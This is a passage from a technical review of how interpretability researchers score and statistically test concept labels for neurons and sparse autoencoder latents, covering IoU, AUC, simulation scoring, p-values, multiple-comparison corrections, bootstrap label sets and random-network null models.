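IoU halves in both tests, however rare the concept is, while the change in accuracy shrinks as γ does. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, each class makes up 0.1% of the images. For a unit that detects one class perfectly, removing half the labels lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995, because the 99.9% of images without the class still count as correct.

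Mean activation difference fails for a similar reason. It subtracts a unit's average activation on inputs without the concept from its average on inputs with it. If half the labels disappear, the inputs that keep their labels still have the same average. The others join a much larger group of unlabelled inputs and barely change its average, so the score barely changes.

AUC compares pairs of inputs, one where the unit fires and one where it doesn't, and measures how often the label is higher for the first (ties count as half). If a broad label wrongly covers 0.1% of the inputs where the unit doesn't fire, 99.9% of these comparisons stay the same, so the score barely drops. The reversed version barely drops when a label is too narrow.

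The results on real units fit this explanation. In the missing-labels test, accuracy did not fall for any of the ImageNet output neurons. For the units tested on bird attributes, which each occur in at least 5% of photographs, accuracy fell for 87% of units in one setting and all of them in the other.

Even a drop of 0.0005 leaves the right label in first place, which is some reason to accept a smaller minimum drop. When Oikarinen and colleagues lowered the minimum to 0.0001 in the extra-labels test, accuracy fell by at least that much for 99.9% of ImageNet output neurons, up from about 62%. But a still rarer concept would push the drop below any fixed minimum, and noisy labels can easily hide differences that small. Changing the minimum would not help purity scores, because adding labels can never lower them.

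### Ranking the right label first

The second test measures how well the scores can be used to pick out the right label among many wrong ones. The researchers paired every unit in a set with every candidate concept, scored all the pairs, and sorted them by score. The result is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one, and near 0 if the scores are random. In total, they tested more than a million pairs in ten settings.

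Correlation came first with an average of 0.88, and Spearman correlation came last with 0.09. Spearman correlation uses the rank of each activation instead of its size. Most inputs neither contain the concept nor activate the unit, so most of the ranking reflects tiny, irrelevant differences among activations. Correlation has an advantage over IoU because it uses the size of each activation, while IoU needs a threshold, and no single threshold suits every unit.

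The averages don't show how much a formula's result depends on which wrong concepts are among the candidates. A formula can do very well merely because no candidate is slightly too broad. On the output neurons of one ImageNet classifier, purity scored 0.999 when the only candidates were the 1,000 classes, which hardly overlap. When the researchers added broader categories, along with units for them, purity fell to 0.08, while IoU still scored 0.88 and correlation 0.94.

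The results also depend on the quality of the labels. Correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.70 on the same neurons when labels from an image-recognition model replaced the dataset's own. For the directions trained to detect bird attributes, correlation reached only 0.47, although no other score did better.

This test gives weaker evidence than the first for preferring IoU to coverage. Coverage scored 0.80 and IoU 0.81, a difference too small to show which is better. The main evidence against coverage comes from the missing-labels test.

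### Simulation scoring

Few datasets label every word of a text with all the concepts a neuron might respond to. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had a language model supply the labels. Their method, simulation scoring, works as follows:

1. Run many texts through the network and find those that activate the neuron most. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the researchers ran 50,000 examples and used the top 20.
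2. Show these to GPT-4, which writes a description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give a language model the description and some text, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each word or word fragment.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The predictions replace the label list c. When it announced the work, OpenAI cautioned that even a high-scoring description could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation.

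Correlation passes both sanity tests, but simulation scoring usually applies it to a sample drawn half from the neuron's top activations and half at random, because predicting activations takes a lot of compute. This top-and-random sampling makes correlation fail the extra-labels test.

To see why, suppose a neuron fires on words for dogs, which make up 1% of a text, and the description says "animals", which covers dogs and another 1% of the text. Oikarinen and colleagues used a sample of 25 top activations and 25 random inputs. The top activations are all dogs, so both "dogs" and "animals" fit them. The two descriptions get different scores only if at least one random input is another animal, which happens in 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%, of samples. Oikarinen and colleagues' simulations agree closely with this calculation. Extra labels lowered the score in 22.6% of trials at a base rate of 1%, and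 in only 2.7% at 0.1%.

The problem is therefore worst for units that fire rarely, as sparse autoencoder latents do by design. EleutherAI, a research group that develops scoring methods for latents, makes the same criticism and expects the problem to get worse as autoencoders grow and their latents become more specific. The problem also helps explain why Huang, Geiger and colleagues found, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, that descriptions with very high simulation scores can have low F1 scores.

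Weighting the sample to undo the oversampling removes the bias, but 25 random inputs still contain little evidence about rare mistakes. It is better to choose inputs on which a description is likely to be wrong. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues use a model to select the most informative inputs for human raters and a statistical method to combine the raters' noisy answers. Together, these two steps reduce the cost of human evaluation about 40-fold, which makes it practical to ask people about more than the top activations.

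### Scoring on generated images

With image models, researchers can make inputs to fit a description. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, generate 50 pictures of the concept, using prompts such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by its name, and record the unit's activations. They compare these with the activations on ordinary photographs, which serve as controls, using two scores:

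- AUC (the reversed version in the table above) is the share of pairs, one control and one generated picture, in which the generated picture activates the unit more.
- Mean activation difference is the average activation on generated pictures minus the average on controls, divided by the standard deviation of the controls.

This method can test any description that an image generator can draw, without a labelled dataset. It remains in use. For example, *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to refine descriptions of vision neurons step by step, was evaluated with both scores.

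It has the opposite weakness to simulation scoring, in that it barely penalizes descriptions that are too narrow. Suppose a unit that fires on all pets is described as "dog". The generated dogs all activate it. The cats among the control photographs activate it too, which ought to count against "dog", but they are so few that they hardly affect either score. "Dog" therefore scores as well as "pet", and it scores better if the unit responds slightly more strongly to dogs than to cats. Oikarinen and colleagues trace this to the labels. Only the generated pictures are labeled as dogs, so any dogs among the controls are labeled as not dogs. A score fails the missing-labels test if it barely changes when labels are missing in this way.

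Kopf and colleagues checked their method on output neurons. For four image classifiers, the true class scored an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, while randomly chosen classes scored 0.44 to 0.49. This shows that the method can reject a label like "submarine" for a neuron that detects coffee mugs, but not that it can reject "red coffee mug", the kind of mistake it tends to miss.

The method also gives low scores to descriptions that are hard to draw. MILAN, one of the labelling methods Kopf and colleagues compared, did little better than chance, partly because it produced phrases such as "white areas" and "similar patterns". But "white areas" may be correct for some units, and it is understandable to people, which is the requirement Kopf and colleagues cite in defence of the low scores.

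Generated pictures work well for measuring coverage and top activations for measuring purity, so Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining the two measurements into an F1 score. A second model could instead label every image, including the controls, so that the cats and dogs among them are counted correctly.

### What counts as a high IoU

IoU passes both sanity tests, but its values are hard to interpret without knowing how much of the data a concept covers. Suppose that a unit fires at a share a of locations, the concept covers a share c, and both hold at a share x. Then

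IoU = x / (a + c − x),

which increases with x. If the unit and the concept are unrelated, x is about ac. The overlap can be no larger than the smaller of a and c. The floor and ceiling of IoU are therefore

floor = ac / (a + c − ac), ceiling = min(a, c) / max(a, c).

Network Dissection sets a to 0.005. A concept that covers 5% of locations then has a ceiling of 0.1, as mentioned earlier, and a floor of 0.00025 / 0.05475, or about 0.005. The last column below shows the share of the unit's firings that must fall on the concept for the score to reach the method's cut-off of 0.04.

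| Concept covers | Floor | Ceiling | Purity at IoU 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.5% | 0.003 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

These limits are approximate for Network Dissection because it counts only images with labels of the relevant category, and a unit may fire at more or less than 0.5% of the locations in those images.

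Freiesleben's objection that 0.04 is too low a bar holds for small concepts but not for larger ones. For a concept that covers 0.5% of locations, a purity of 0.08 is enough to pass, as it was for the dog neuron. For a concept that covers 5%, a unit that reaches 0.04 scores almost nine times the floor, and 42% of its firings fall on the concept, compared with 5% by chance. The cut-off thus gets stricter as concepts get larger, and no unit can reach it for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of locations. This may partly explain why only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset match any unit, which is another of Freiesleben's objections.

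Similarly, the best example units' IoU of about 0.30 may be better than Freiesleben suggests. A unit with that score that fires at 0.5% of locations could have any purity from 0.30 to 1. If its purity is 1, every firing falls on the concept, which covers 1.7% of locations. The unit would then reliably indicate the concept but miss most of its area. Without the concept's base rate, a reader can't tell whether 0.30 is poor or close to the best possible score.

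These calculations don't address another objection, which is that several units can match the same concept. In ResNet, the network with the most interpretable units by this method, up to 37 units match "airplane". All of these labels could be right, but none of the units would be the only airplane neuron.

### Wrong labels that the tests don't imitate

Oikarinen and colleagues describe their sanity tests as necessary but not sufficient conditions for a good score. One reason they are not sufficient is that they change labels at random. Random extra labels mostly land on inputs where the unit doesn't fire, so they lower a good score. Labels for a proxy are systematic and can land exactly where the unit fires. For the unit that fired on dogs, leads and collars, adding labels for leads and collars to "dog" raised the IoU from 0.83 to 1.

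The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the tests with real categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. For 1,000 ImageNet output neurons, they replaced the correct class with the next broader category. For 400 units built to represent broader categories, they replaced the correct category with its largest subcategory. All five passing scores fell for at least 91% of units in both tests. Some failing scores did better than before but still failed. AUC, for example, fell for 52% of units in the extra-labels test, up from 17%.

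This is good evidence that the results hold for labels that are too broad or too narrow in meaning, which Oikarinen and colleagues argue account for most real mistakes. But "dog" and "lead" overlap because dogs often wear leads, not because one is a broader version of the other, and a hierarchy of categories contains no such pairs.

Another limitation is that nobody knew the right concept for the hidden neurons in the first test, so the researchers used the concept with the highest IoU as the correct label. Those results show that scores fall when someone damages the best available label, but they can't show that the label was right.

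Output neurons may not avoid this difficulty. Each is trained to detect a known class, but it can come close to that target by responding partly to other things. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend et al., 2025) reports an example in the "ox" output of an ImageNet classifier. Many of the dataset's photographs of oxen also show carts, palm trees or Indian farmers. Some of the hidden neurons that contributed to the "ox" output responded to these instead of to features such as horns.

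To test how people, carts and palm trees affect the "ox" output, Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures of them without an ox. When a picture showed only one of the three, the output was almost always lower than for real photographs of oxen (AUC above 0.98). When a picture combined all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers more than half the time. The neuron is still a good ox detector by most standards, but "ox" is an incomplete description of what activates it.

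Such cases may be common. Dreyer and colleagues examined 26 more classes and found that in every one the classifier relied on background or accompanying features, such as snow for "shovel". A test on output neurons gives full credit to a score that ranks "shovel" first, even if the neuron also responds to snow. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones, and advise against relying too strongly on the rankings from their second test.

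## What statistical significance says about a neuron's label

With enough candidate labels, one will match a neuron fairly well by chance. To rule this out, researchers often report a p-value, the probability of a match at least as strong as the observed one if some assumption, called the null hypothesis, were true. By convention, they call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

For neuron labels, the null hypothesis is usually that a neuron's activations follow the same distribution whether or not the concept is present. Rejecting it means concluding that the two distributions differ. The difference may be tiny, and something that accompanies the concept may cause it.

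### From AUC to a p-value

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, introduced INVERT, a labelling method with a significance test built in. They were concerned that the low IoU scores of Network Dissection's labels might be due to chance. INVERT scores whole images instead of pixels, and uses the reversed version of AUC from the previous section:

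AUC = U / (n₁ × n₀),

where n₁ images show the concept, n₀ images don't, and U counts the pairs, one image of each kind, in which the image with the concept activates the neuron more. U is also the statistic of the Mann-Whitney test. The test ranks all the images by activation and checks whether those with the concept rank higher or lower than chance would explain. Because it uses only ranks, activations don't need to follow a bell curve.

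If the null hypothesis is true, AUC averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀)). Bykov and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each class. For a single class, the standard deviation is 0.041, so an AUC of 0.58 is significant. For a category that covers half the photographs, an AUC of 0.505 is significant.

The test does weed out arbitrary labels. A poor label that Bykov and colleagues tried on one neuron had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's own labels for it were all below 0.005. But several labels can pass for the same neuron. By changing how rare a concept the search could use, the researchers obtained three labels for another neuron:

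- "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" (0.3% of images, AUC 0.96)
- recreational vehicles or trucks, but not pickups (0.7% of images, AUC 0.92)
- public transport or motor vehicles, but not cars (1.6% of images, AUC 0.82)

All three labels are statistically significant, so the p-value doesn't help us choose between them. The narrowest label has the highest AUC, but this version of AUC barely penalises labels for being too narrow.

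A significant label can also be wrong. INVERT labelled one neuron "African chameleon". Networks trained on ImageNet are known to respond to Chinese watermarks, which the dataset doesn't label, so Bykov and colleagues stamped Chinese characters on 50 photographs and Latin characters on 50 others, and added these to the dataset. INVERT then labelled the neuron "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The original test gave good evidence that chameleon photographs activate the neuron more than other photographs do, but it could not show that chameleons were the reason.

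### Significance and size

A p-value depends on the number of inputs as well as the strength of the match. Suppose a neuron's activations have a correlation of 0.01 with a concept over 100,000 inputs. The test statistic is about 0.01 × √100,000 = 3.16, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. But the concept accounts for only 0.01², or one ten-thousandth, of the variance in the activations.

Large probing datasets make statistically significant results common. Concepts are correlated with one another, since kitchens contain windows and streets contain cars, so a neuron that responds to one concept will usually correlate at least slightly with many others. The null hypothesis of no difference is therefore almost always false, and a test on a large enough dataset will reject it for almost any label.

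Small datasets have the opposite problem. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports the share of latents in vision sparse autoencoders whose predicted and actual activations correlate significantly, using only 10 held-out images per latent. With so few images, a correlation must exceed 0.63 to be significant, so a real but modest match can fail the test, as the paper cautions. A share of significant units is therefore hard to interpret without the number of inputs and the effect sizes.

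### The concept-induction studies

A group at Kansas State University has applied the Mann-Whitney test to neuron labels in several studies. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, set out the procedure for a network that classifies scenes:

1. For each of the 64 neurons in a late layer, collect the images that activate it to at least 80% of its maximum, and those that activate it to at most 20%.
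2. Search about two million categories from Wikipedia for the category, or combination of categories, that best separates the two sets. This step is called concept induction.
3. Search Google Images for the resulting label and run 80% of the pictures through the network. The label counts as "confirmed" if at least 80% of these pictures activate the neuron at all, however often other pictures activate it.
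4. Use the remaining 20% for a Mann-Whitney test, comparing them with pictures found using other labels.

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network and dataset. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of those labels were statistically significant. Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, retrained the network for another purpose and confirmed 25 labels, of which 24 were significant.

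An important strength of the design is that the pictures in the final test were not used to choose the label. But we can learn little from a significant result about how well the neuron detects the concept. The table shows four neurons from the two 2026 studies. The published percentages imply 20 pictures for each label and 1,260 others, so we can calculate AUC from the test results. The last column gives the purity each neuron would have if its concept occurred in 5% of images.

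| Label | Fires on its own pictures | Fires on other pictures | p-value | AUC | Purity at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crosswalk | 95% | 23% | < 0.00001 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| skyscraper | 100% | 65% | < 0.00001 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| car | 100% | 66% | 0.006 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| cars | 95% | 73% | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.06 |

The "car" neuron comes from the retrained network. It fires on every picture of a car and on 66% of the others. If R is the neuron's coverage, F is the share of other images on which it fires and γ is the concept's base rate, then

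purity = γR / (γR + (1 − γ)F) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.664) = 0.07.

The probability that a picture shows a car therefore rises from 5% to about 7% if the neuron fires. This calculation counts any activation above zero as firing, as the studies do. With a higher threshold, firing would be much better evidence of a skyscraper for the "skyscraper" neuron, because its median activation is 3.87 on skyscrapers and 0.68 on other pictures. The "car" neuron's medians are closer, at 1.84 and 0.81, and if a picture of a car is paired with a picture of something else, the car activates the neuron more strongly in only about two pairs out of three.

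The last two rows also show how unstable a p-value can be with 20 pictures. The "cars" neuron, which comes from the network before retraining, has firing rates similar to those of the "car" neuron, but only one of the two labels is significant.

Dalal and two of the same colleagues recognised that confirmed neurons often fire on unrelated images, and *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) measures how often at several thresholds. A neuron labelled "buffet" exceeds 20% of its maximum activation on 12.4% of images without a buffet. The researchers infer that when the neuron exceeds this threshold, the detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. This confuses the share of buffet-free images that activate the neuron with the share of activating images that are buffet-free. The neuron fires on 84% of buffet images at the lowest threshold,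 so it fires on at most 84% of them at the 20% threshold. If 5% of images show a buffet, at least 74% of the detections at the 20% threshold are wrong.

The choice of comparison pictures matters too. The "car" test compares pictures from a search for cars with pictures from searches for things like bidets, snowy mountains and fruit bowls, so a neuron that responds to roads would pass it. Similarly, Dalal and colleagues suggested that other road elements might explain why a neuron labelled "crosswalk" fired on some pictures from other searches. Comparing cars with empty roads would be more informative. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes this point about latents, treating a description as a hypothesis to test on held-out examples and "hard negatives", which are inputs that lack the concept but are easy to confuse with it.

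### Searching many neurons and concepts

If a researcher tests 64 neurons against 1,000 concepts at the 0.05 level, about 3,200 of the 64,000 pairs will be significant on average even if no neuron is related to any concept. A neuron's label is the concept that matches it best in such a search, so a p-value calculated as if that concept were the only one tested is too low.

There are two common kinds of correction. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that one kind limits the probability of even a single false positive. Without correction, that probability is 64% for 20 independent tests at a threshold of 0.05. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The other kind limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported results. It is less strict and suits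 a researcher who can tolerate a few wrong labels in a long list.

INVERT searches 1,473 single concepts, so an unrelated neuron would have about 74 significant labels on average. A Bonferroni correction would raise the AUC needed for significance with a class of 50 images from 0.58 to about 0.67. The three vehicle labels came from a larger search over formulas, but their scores are high enough to remain significant after a correction for ten billion candidates, so chance is not a serious explanation for them.

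Because the concept-induction studies use new pictures, they don't need to correct for the two million categories, but they still need to correct for the number of neurons tested. Applying the Bonferroni correction to the published p-values reduces the number of significant labels from 29 to 26 and from 24 to 22. The "car" neuron's label is among those no longer significant.

Searching for the best-matching concept also inflates its score. Suppose we correlate a neuron with 1,000 independent concepts over 1,000 inputs, and it is unrelated to all of them. The correlations will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the largest will typically be about 0.10. On new inputs, the top concept's correlation would be zero on average. Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse, and it affects real matches as well as false ones. To avoid it, researchers can choose the label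 on one set of inputs and report its score on another.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a control on the false discovery rate to sparse autoencoder latents. The study takes the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in a small language model and asks which ones help predict whether a film review is positive or negative. For each latent, Enkhbayar constructs a "knockoff", an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other latents but no relation to the reviews beyond what the latents already carry. A classifier then receives both, and the statistic for latent j is

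Wⱼ = |weight of latent j| − |weight of its knockoff|.

A useless latent is as likely to get a negative W as a positive one, so the number of strongly negative values gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are false. Enkhbayar chose a cut-off that keeps the estimated share of false positives below 10%, and selected 129 latents.

This is a better procedure than reporting every correlation, but Enkhbayar draws conclusions that are too strong. One is that the other 75% of latents are noise or spurious. A latent can also fail the test because the data are too limited, or because another latent carries the same information. The guarantee requires knowing how the latents are distributed, and Enkhbayar approximates them with a bell curve, although many latents are zero on most inputs. Enkhbayar also calls the selected latents genuine computational patterns, but the test measures only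 their association with the labels on the reviews. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such associations do not in general determine how changing a latent affects the output.

### A neuron for transport accidents

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) searched TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, for neurons that respond to a single concept. Its test corrected for this search. The model predicted four outcomes for emergency patients, such as whether they would be hospitalised, from 64 features, including medical history and vital signs. The concepts were diagnostic codes.

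The method starts from the mutual information between each neuron's activations and each code. For a given neuron and code, let q be the share of all N neurons that have at least as much mutual information with that code. Then

surprisal = −log q,

selectivity = surprisal for this code / sum of the neuron's surprisals for all codes.

Surprisal is high if few other neurons match the code as well as this one does, and selectivity is high if the neuron ranks much higher for this code than for others. The null hypothesis is that no neuron has a preference for any code. Under this hypothesis, if the scores are independent and follow the same distribution, the p-value for surprisal is q, and the p-value for a selectivity of s with C codes is (1 − s)^(C − 1). Knauer and Rodner multiply the smaller p-value by 2NC, the total number of tests.

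For each outcome, they reported the neuron and code with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity. Two of the four pairs were significant.

| Predicted outcome | Diagnostic code | Surprisal | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Hospitalisation | transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
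| Death in hospital | transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The last row has the highest possible surprisal and the highest p-value, because q can't be lower than 1/N, and multiplying 1/N by 2NC gives 2C, which is always more than 1. Surprisal therefore can't make a pair significant by itself, and Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides the result.

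Surprisal also depends only on a neuron's rank. Every code has a top-ranked neuron, even if no neuron carries much information about that code. The neuron labelled "transport accidents" for hospitalisation has a surprisal of 5.80, which means it ranked seventh for that code among the 2,304 neurons in the examined layers of TabPFN, since −log(7 / 2,304) = 5.80.

To see what this neuron might be responding to, Knauer and Rodner took the patients with the transport-accident code and looked for the features that shared the most information with its activations. The top three were recent hospitalisations, oxygen saturation and the emergency severity index, a score that staff assign at triage. Knauer and Rodner suggest that the neuron may combine signs of a chest injury from an accident. But low oxygen and an urgent triage score are common in many serious conditions, and recent hospitalisations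 suggest an illness that began before the accident. The three features are at least as consistent with a neuron that tracks how sick a patient is. We could test this by comparing the neuron's activations for accident victims with those for other patients who have similar values for all three features. The p-value can't separate the two explanations, because its null hypothesis is that the neuron has no preference for any code, and a neuron that tracks severity could also prefer some codes.

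The p-value is also uncertain because the scores are not independent. Neurons in the same network share inputs, and diagnostic codes overlap. Knauer and Rodner list this dependence as a limitation, and they also list the unreliable scores that rare codes give.

Their follow-up, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), fixes much of this. They use mutual information directly instead of ranks, and exclude low- and mid-level codes with fewer than 100 cases. They also replace the theoretical null distribution with a permutation test. They shuffle the patients' codes many times, keeping each patient's set of codes together, and recompute all the scores after each shuffle. An observed score must exceed the highest score from almost every shuffle. This corrects for the whole search while preserving the relations among the codes.

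In a newer version of TabPFN, fewer than 1% of neurons passed. The best pairs involved codes such as obesity, heart failure and depressive episodes, not transport accidents. The model and the method both changed, so this doesn't refute the earlier label, but it doesn't support it either.

### How far a score may be from its true value

A p-value concerns whether there is any match at all. It is often more useful to know how far the measured score might be from the score on all the inputs the network could receive. Yan and colleagues derive such a margin, and it allows for the search over concepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured and true scores of every candidate concept differ by no more than

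√( ln(2|C| / δ) / (2m) ),

where |C| is the number of candidates and m is the number of images that count towards the score. For a single concept, the logarithm would contain 2/δ. The researchers divide δ by |C| so that the chance of an error larger than the margin, added up over all the concepts, is at most δ.

Suppose we test the dog neuron from the first section on 10,000 independent images. With 1,000 candidate concepts and 95% confidence, the logarithm is ln(40,000) ≈ 10.6.

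| Score | Images that count | Measured value | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.023 |
| IoU | 700 | 0.43 | 0.087 |
| Purity | 500 | 0.60 | 0.103 |
| Coverage | 500 | 0.60 | 0.103 |

IoU has a wider margin than accuracy because it ignores the 9,300 images that have no dog and don't make the neuron fire. The true IoU could be from 0.34 to 0.52. Accuracy has the narrowest margin, and Yan and colleagues found in simulations that it converges fastest, but this doesn't make it the best score. A neuron that never fired would score only 0.01 lower on these images, and accuracy's margin of 0.023 is too wide to separate the two.

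Some scores are very uncertain for rare concepts. For AUC, m is the number of images multiplied by γ(1 − γ), where γ is the concept's base rate. The margin is 0.11 for a concept that occurs in 5% of the images. At 0.1%, the margin is 0.73, which is too wide to be useful for a score between 0 and 1.

The chosen label's true score could be lower than the best candidate's by up to twice the margin, because the chosen label's measured score may be one margin too high and the best candidate's one margin too low. With 700 images counting toward each score, that is a difference of up to 0.17 in IoU. Halving it would take four times as many images. Adding candidates has a much smaller effect, because the margin depends on the logarithm of their number. Going from 1,000 concepts to 20,000 raises the margin for IoU only from 0.087 to 0.099.

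These figures require images drawn independently from the population of interest. Yan and colleagues say most methods meet this condition and cite Network Dissection as an example. But Network Dissection calculates IoU from pixels, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. A million pixels from 1,000 photographs contain much less evidence than a million separate photographs, so using the number of pixels as m would be a mistake.

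Yan and colleagues call their result a guarantee of faithfulness, but it covers only the label's similarity to the neuron. A neuron that responds to lawns could produce the same counts as the dog neuron, and its true IoU for "dog" would still be between 0.34 and 0.52 with the same confidence. The margin accounts for sampling error, but it can't be used to tell whether the neuron responds to dogs or to lawns.

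### Labels that change from sample to sample

The label itself might also change if the researcher had happened to collect different images. Yan and colleagues estimate how often this would happen with the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique:

1. Draw images at random from the probing dataset, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some images will appear several times and others not at all.
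2. Run the labelling method on the new dataset and record the label.
3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each label appears.
4. Starting with the most frequent label, add labels to a set until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

The researchers report this set, which they call a bootstrap explanation, instead of a single label. They tested two labelling methods, Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect. CLIP-Dissect compares a neuron's activations with the output of a model that matches images to text. The table shows how often the most frequent label appeared and how many labels it took to cover 90% of the runs.

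| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79%, 2.1 labels | 67%, 3.1 labels |
| ViT-B/16 | 91%, 1.3 labels | 51%, 5.9 labels |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 28%, 7.0 labels | 54%, 5.6 labels |

For ConvNeXt-Base, a neuron's most frequent label from Network Dissection appeared in only 28% of runs on average. Publishing one label per neuron would hide this instability. Some of the labels may be near-synonyms, which would make the instability less serious, but readers can judge this only if they see all the labels. The procedure takes little extra compute because the network has to process each image only once. In one test with CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs added about 30% to the computing time.

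Yan and colleagues also prove a theorem about the probability that the set contains the right concept. If the right concept is missing, nearly all the runs must have produced other concepts, which is very unlikely if each run is usually correct. The proof assumes that the 100 runs are independent, but they all draw on the same probing dataset. If that dataset favours a wrong label, most of the runs will produce it, and adding more runs won't help.

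The theorem also assumes that the right concept's true score leads every other candidate's by some fixed amount. For a single run to be correct with 95% probability, the formula requires this lead to be twice the margin, which is 0.17 with 1,000 concepts and 700 images counting towards IoU. Few neurons could meet this requirement. In the layer that Mu and Andreas studied, the best single concept had an average IoU of only 0.059, so its lead over the second-best concept was usually even smaller. A larger probing dataset would reduce the lead required.

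Finally, the right concept must be among the candidates. If nobody has labelled the lawns, a neuron that responds to lawns may receive the label "dog" in all 100 runs, in which case the bootstrap explanation will contain only "dog".

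## Scores from random networks and unrelated brain recordings

The significance tests in the previous section use a formula or shuffled labels to estimate which scores chance would produce. A more direct check is to run the whole scoring procedure on a system that lacks the relation being tested. Researchers call such a system a null model. If a network with random weights yields as many "dog" neurons as a trained one, with scores just as high, then the scores are no evidence that training produced dog neurons. But a null model always shares some properties with the system being tested, so the conclusion depends on which properties it lacks.

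### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues included a check of this kind in Network Dissection. An earlier study had found that single units were no easier to interpret than random weighted sums of units. If that were true in general, most directions in activation space would match concepts, and we would learn nothing special about a neuron from its match with a concept.

To test this, they took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. The units' activations for an input x form a vector f(x), which the researchers multiplied by a random rotation matrix Q:

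r = Q f(x).

Each entry of r is a weighted sum of all 256 original units. The rotation loses no information. If g is the rest of the network, then g(Qᵀr) equals g(f(x)), so the rotated network classifies every image as before. Bau and colleagues then counted how many different concepts matched at least one of the 256 new units with an IoU above 0.04. The count was 80% lower than for the original units, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation on versions of AlexNet trained on two other image collections, and the count fell significantly in both.

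This is good evidence that the original matches depend on the neurons and would not appear in just any direction. A random direction mixes units that respond to different things, so its strongest activations have little in common. Still, the rotated layer had about a fifth as many matching concepts as the original, so some matches at this cut-off occur even in random directions.

The rotated network also performs as well as the original with far fewer matches, so a network's performance and the alignment of its neurons can vary separately. Training can have a similar effect. When Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations, its accuracy was 50.5% instead of 50.0%, but it had significantly fewer detectors.

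The rotation comparison tested neurons only against random directions, so a direction fitted to a concept might match it better than any neuron does. The rotated layer also still contained everything the network had learned, so the comparison couldn't show whether a match requires learning. Bau and colleagues did find that object and part detectors began to appear only after about 10,000 of 300,000 training steps. Later studies looked for selective units in untrained networks.

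### Selective units in untrained networks

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and showed it greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. They called a unit face-selective if it responded more to faces than to the other pictures, with a p-value below 0.001. The last convolutional layer has 43,264 units, counting each position of each filter separately, and on average 250 of them were face-selective.

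The researchers did not correct for the number of units, but chance is a poor explanation because at that threshold it would produce at most about 43 face-selective units on average. The units also responded more strongly to faces in four sets of pictures that were not used to select them. They responded less to scrambled faces, which suggests that eyes or mouths alone were not enough. Their average selectivity was comparable to that of face cells in monkeys, although the two distributions had different shapes.

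It is less certain what the units detect. With four kinds of object for comparison, a unit that responds to a light oval with darker patches could be classed as a face unit. An earlier report from the same group partly addresses this. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled AlexNet's weights, compared faces with 15 other classes, and still found face-selective units.

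Kim and colleagues (2021) reported that units selective for the number of items in a picture also arise without training. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* confirms this in another network, where about a third of the number-selective units responded most to an empty picture. Most of the untrained units preferred the smallest or largest numbers, which suggests that their activations only rise or fall with the number of items. After training, more units peaked at a number in between, as real neurons do, and average responses varied less. Testing only for number selectivity would miss these differences.

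### Autoencoders on random language models

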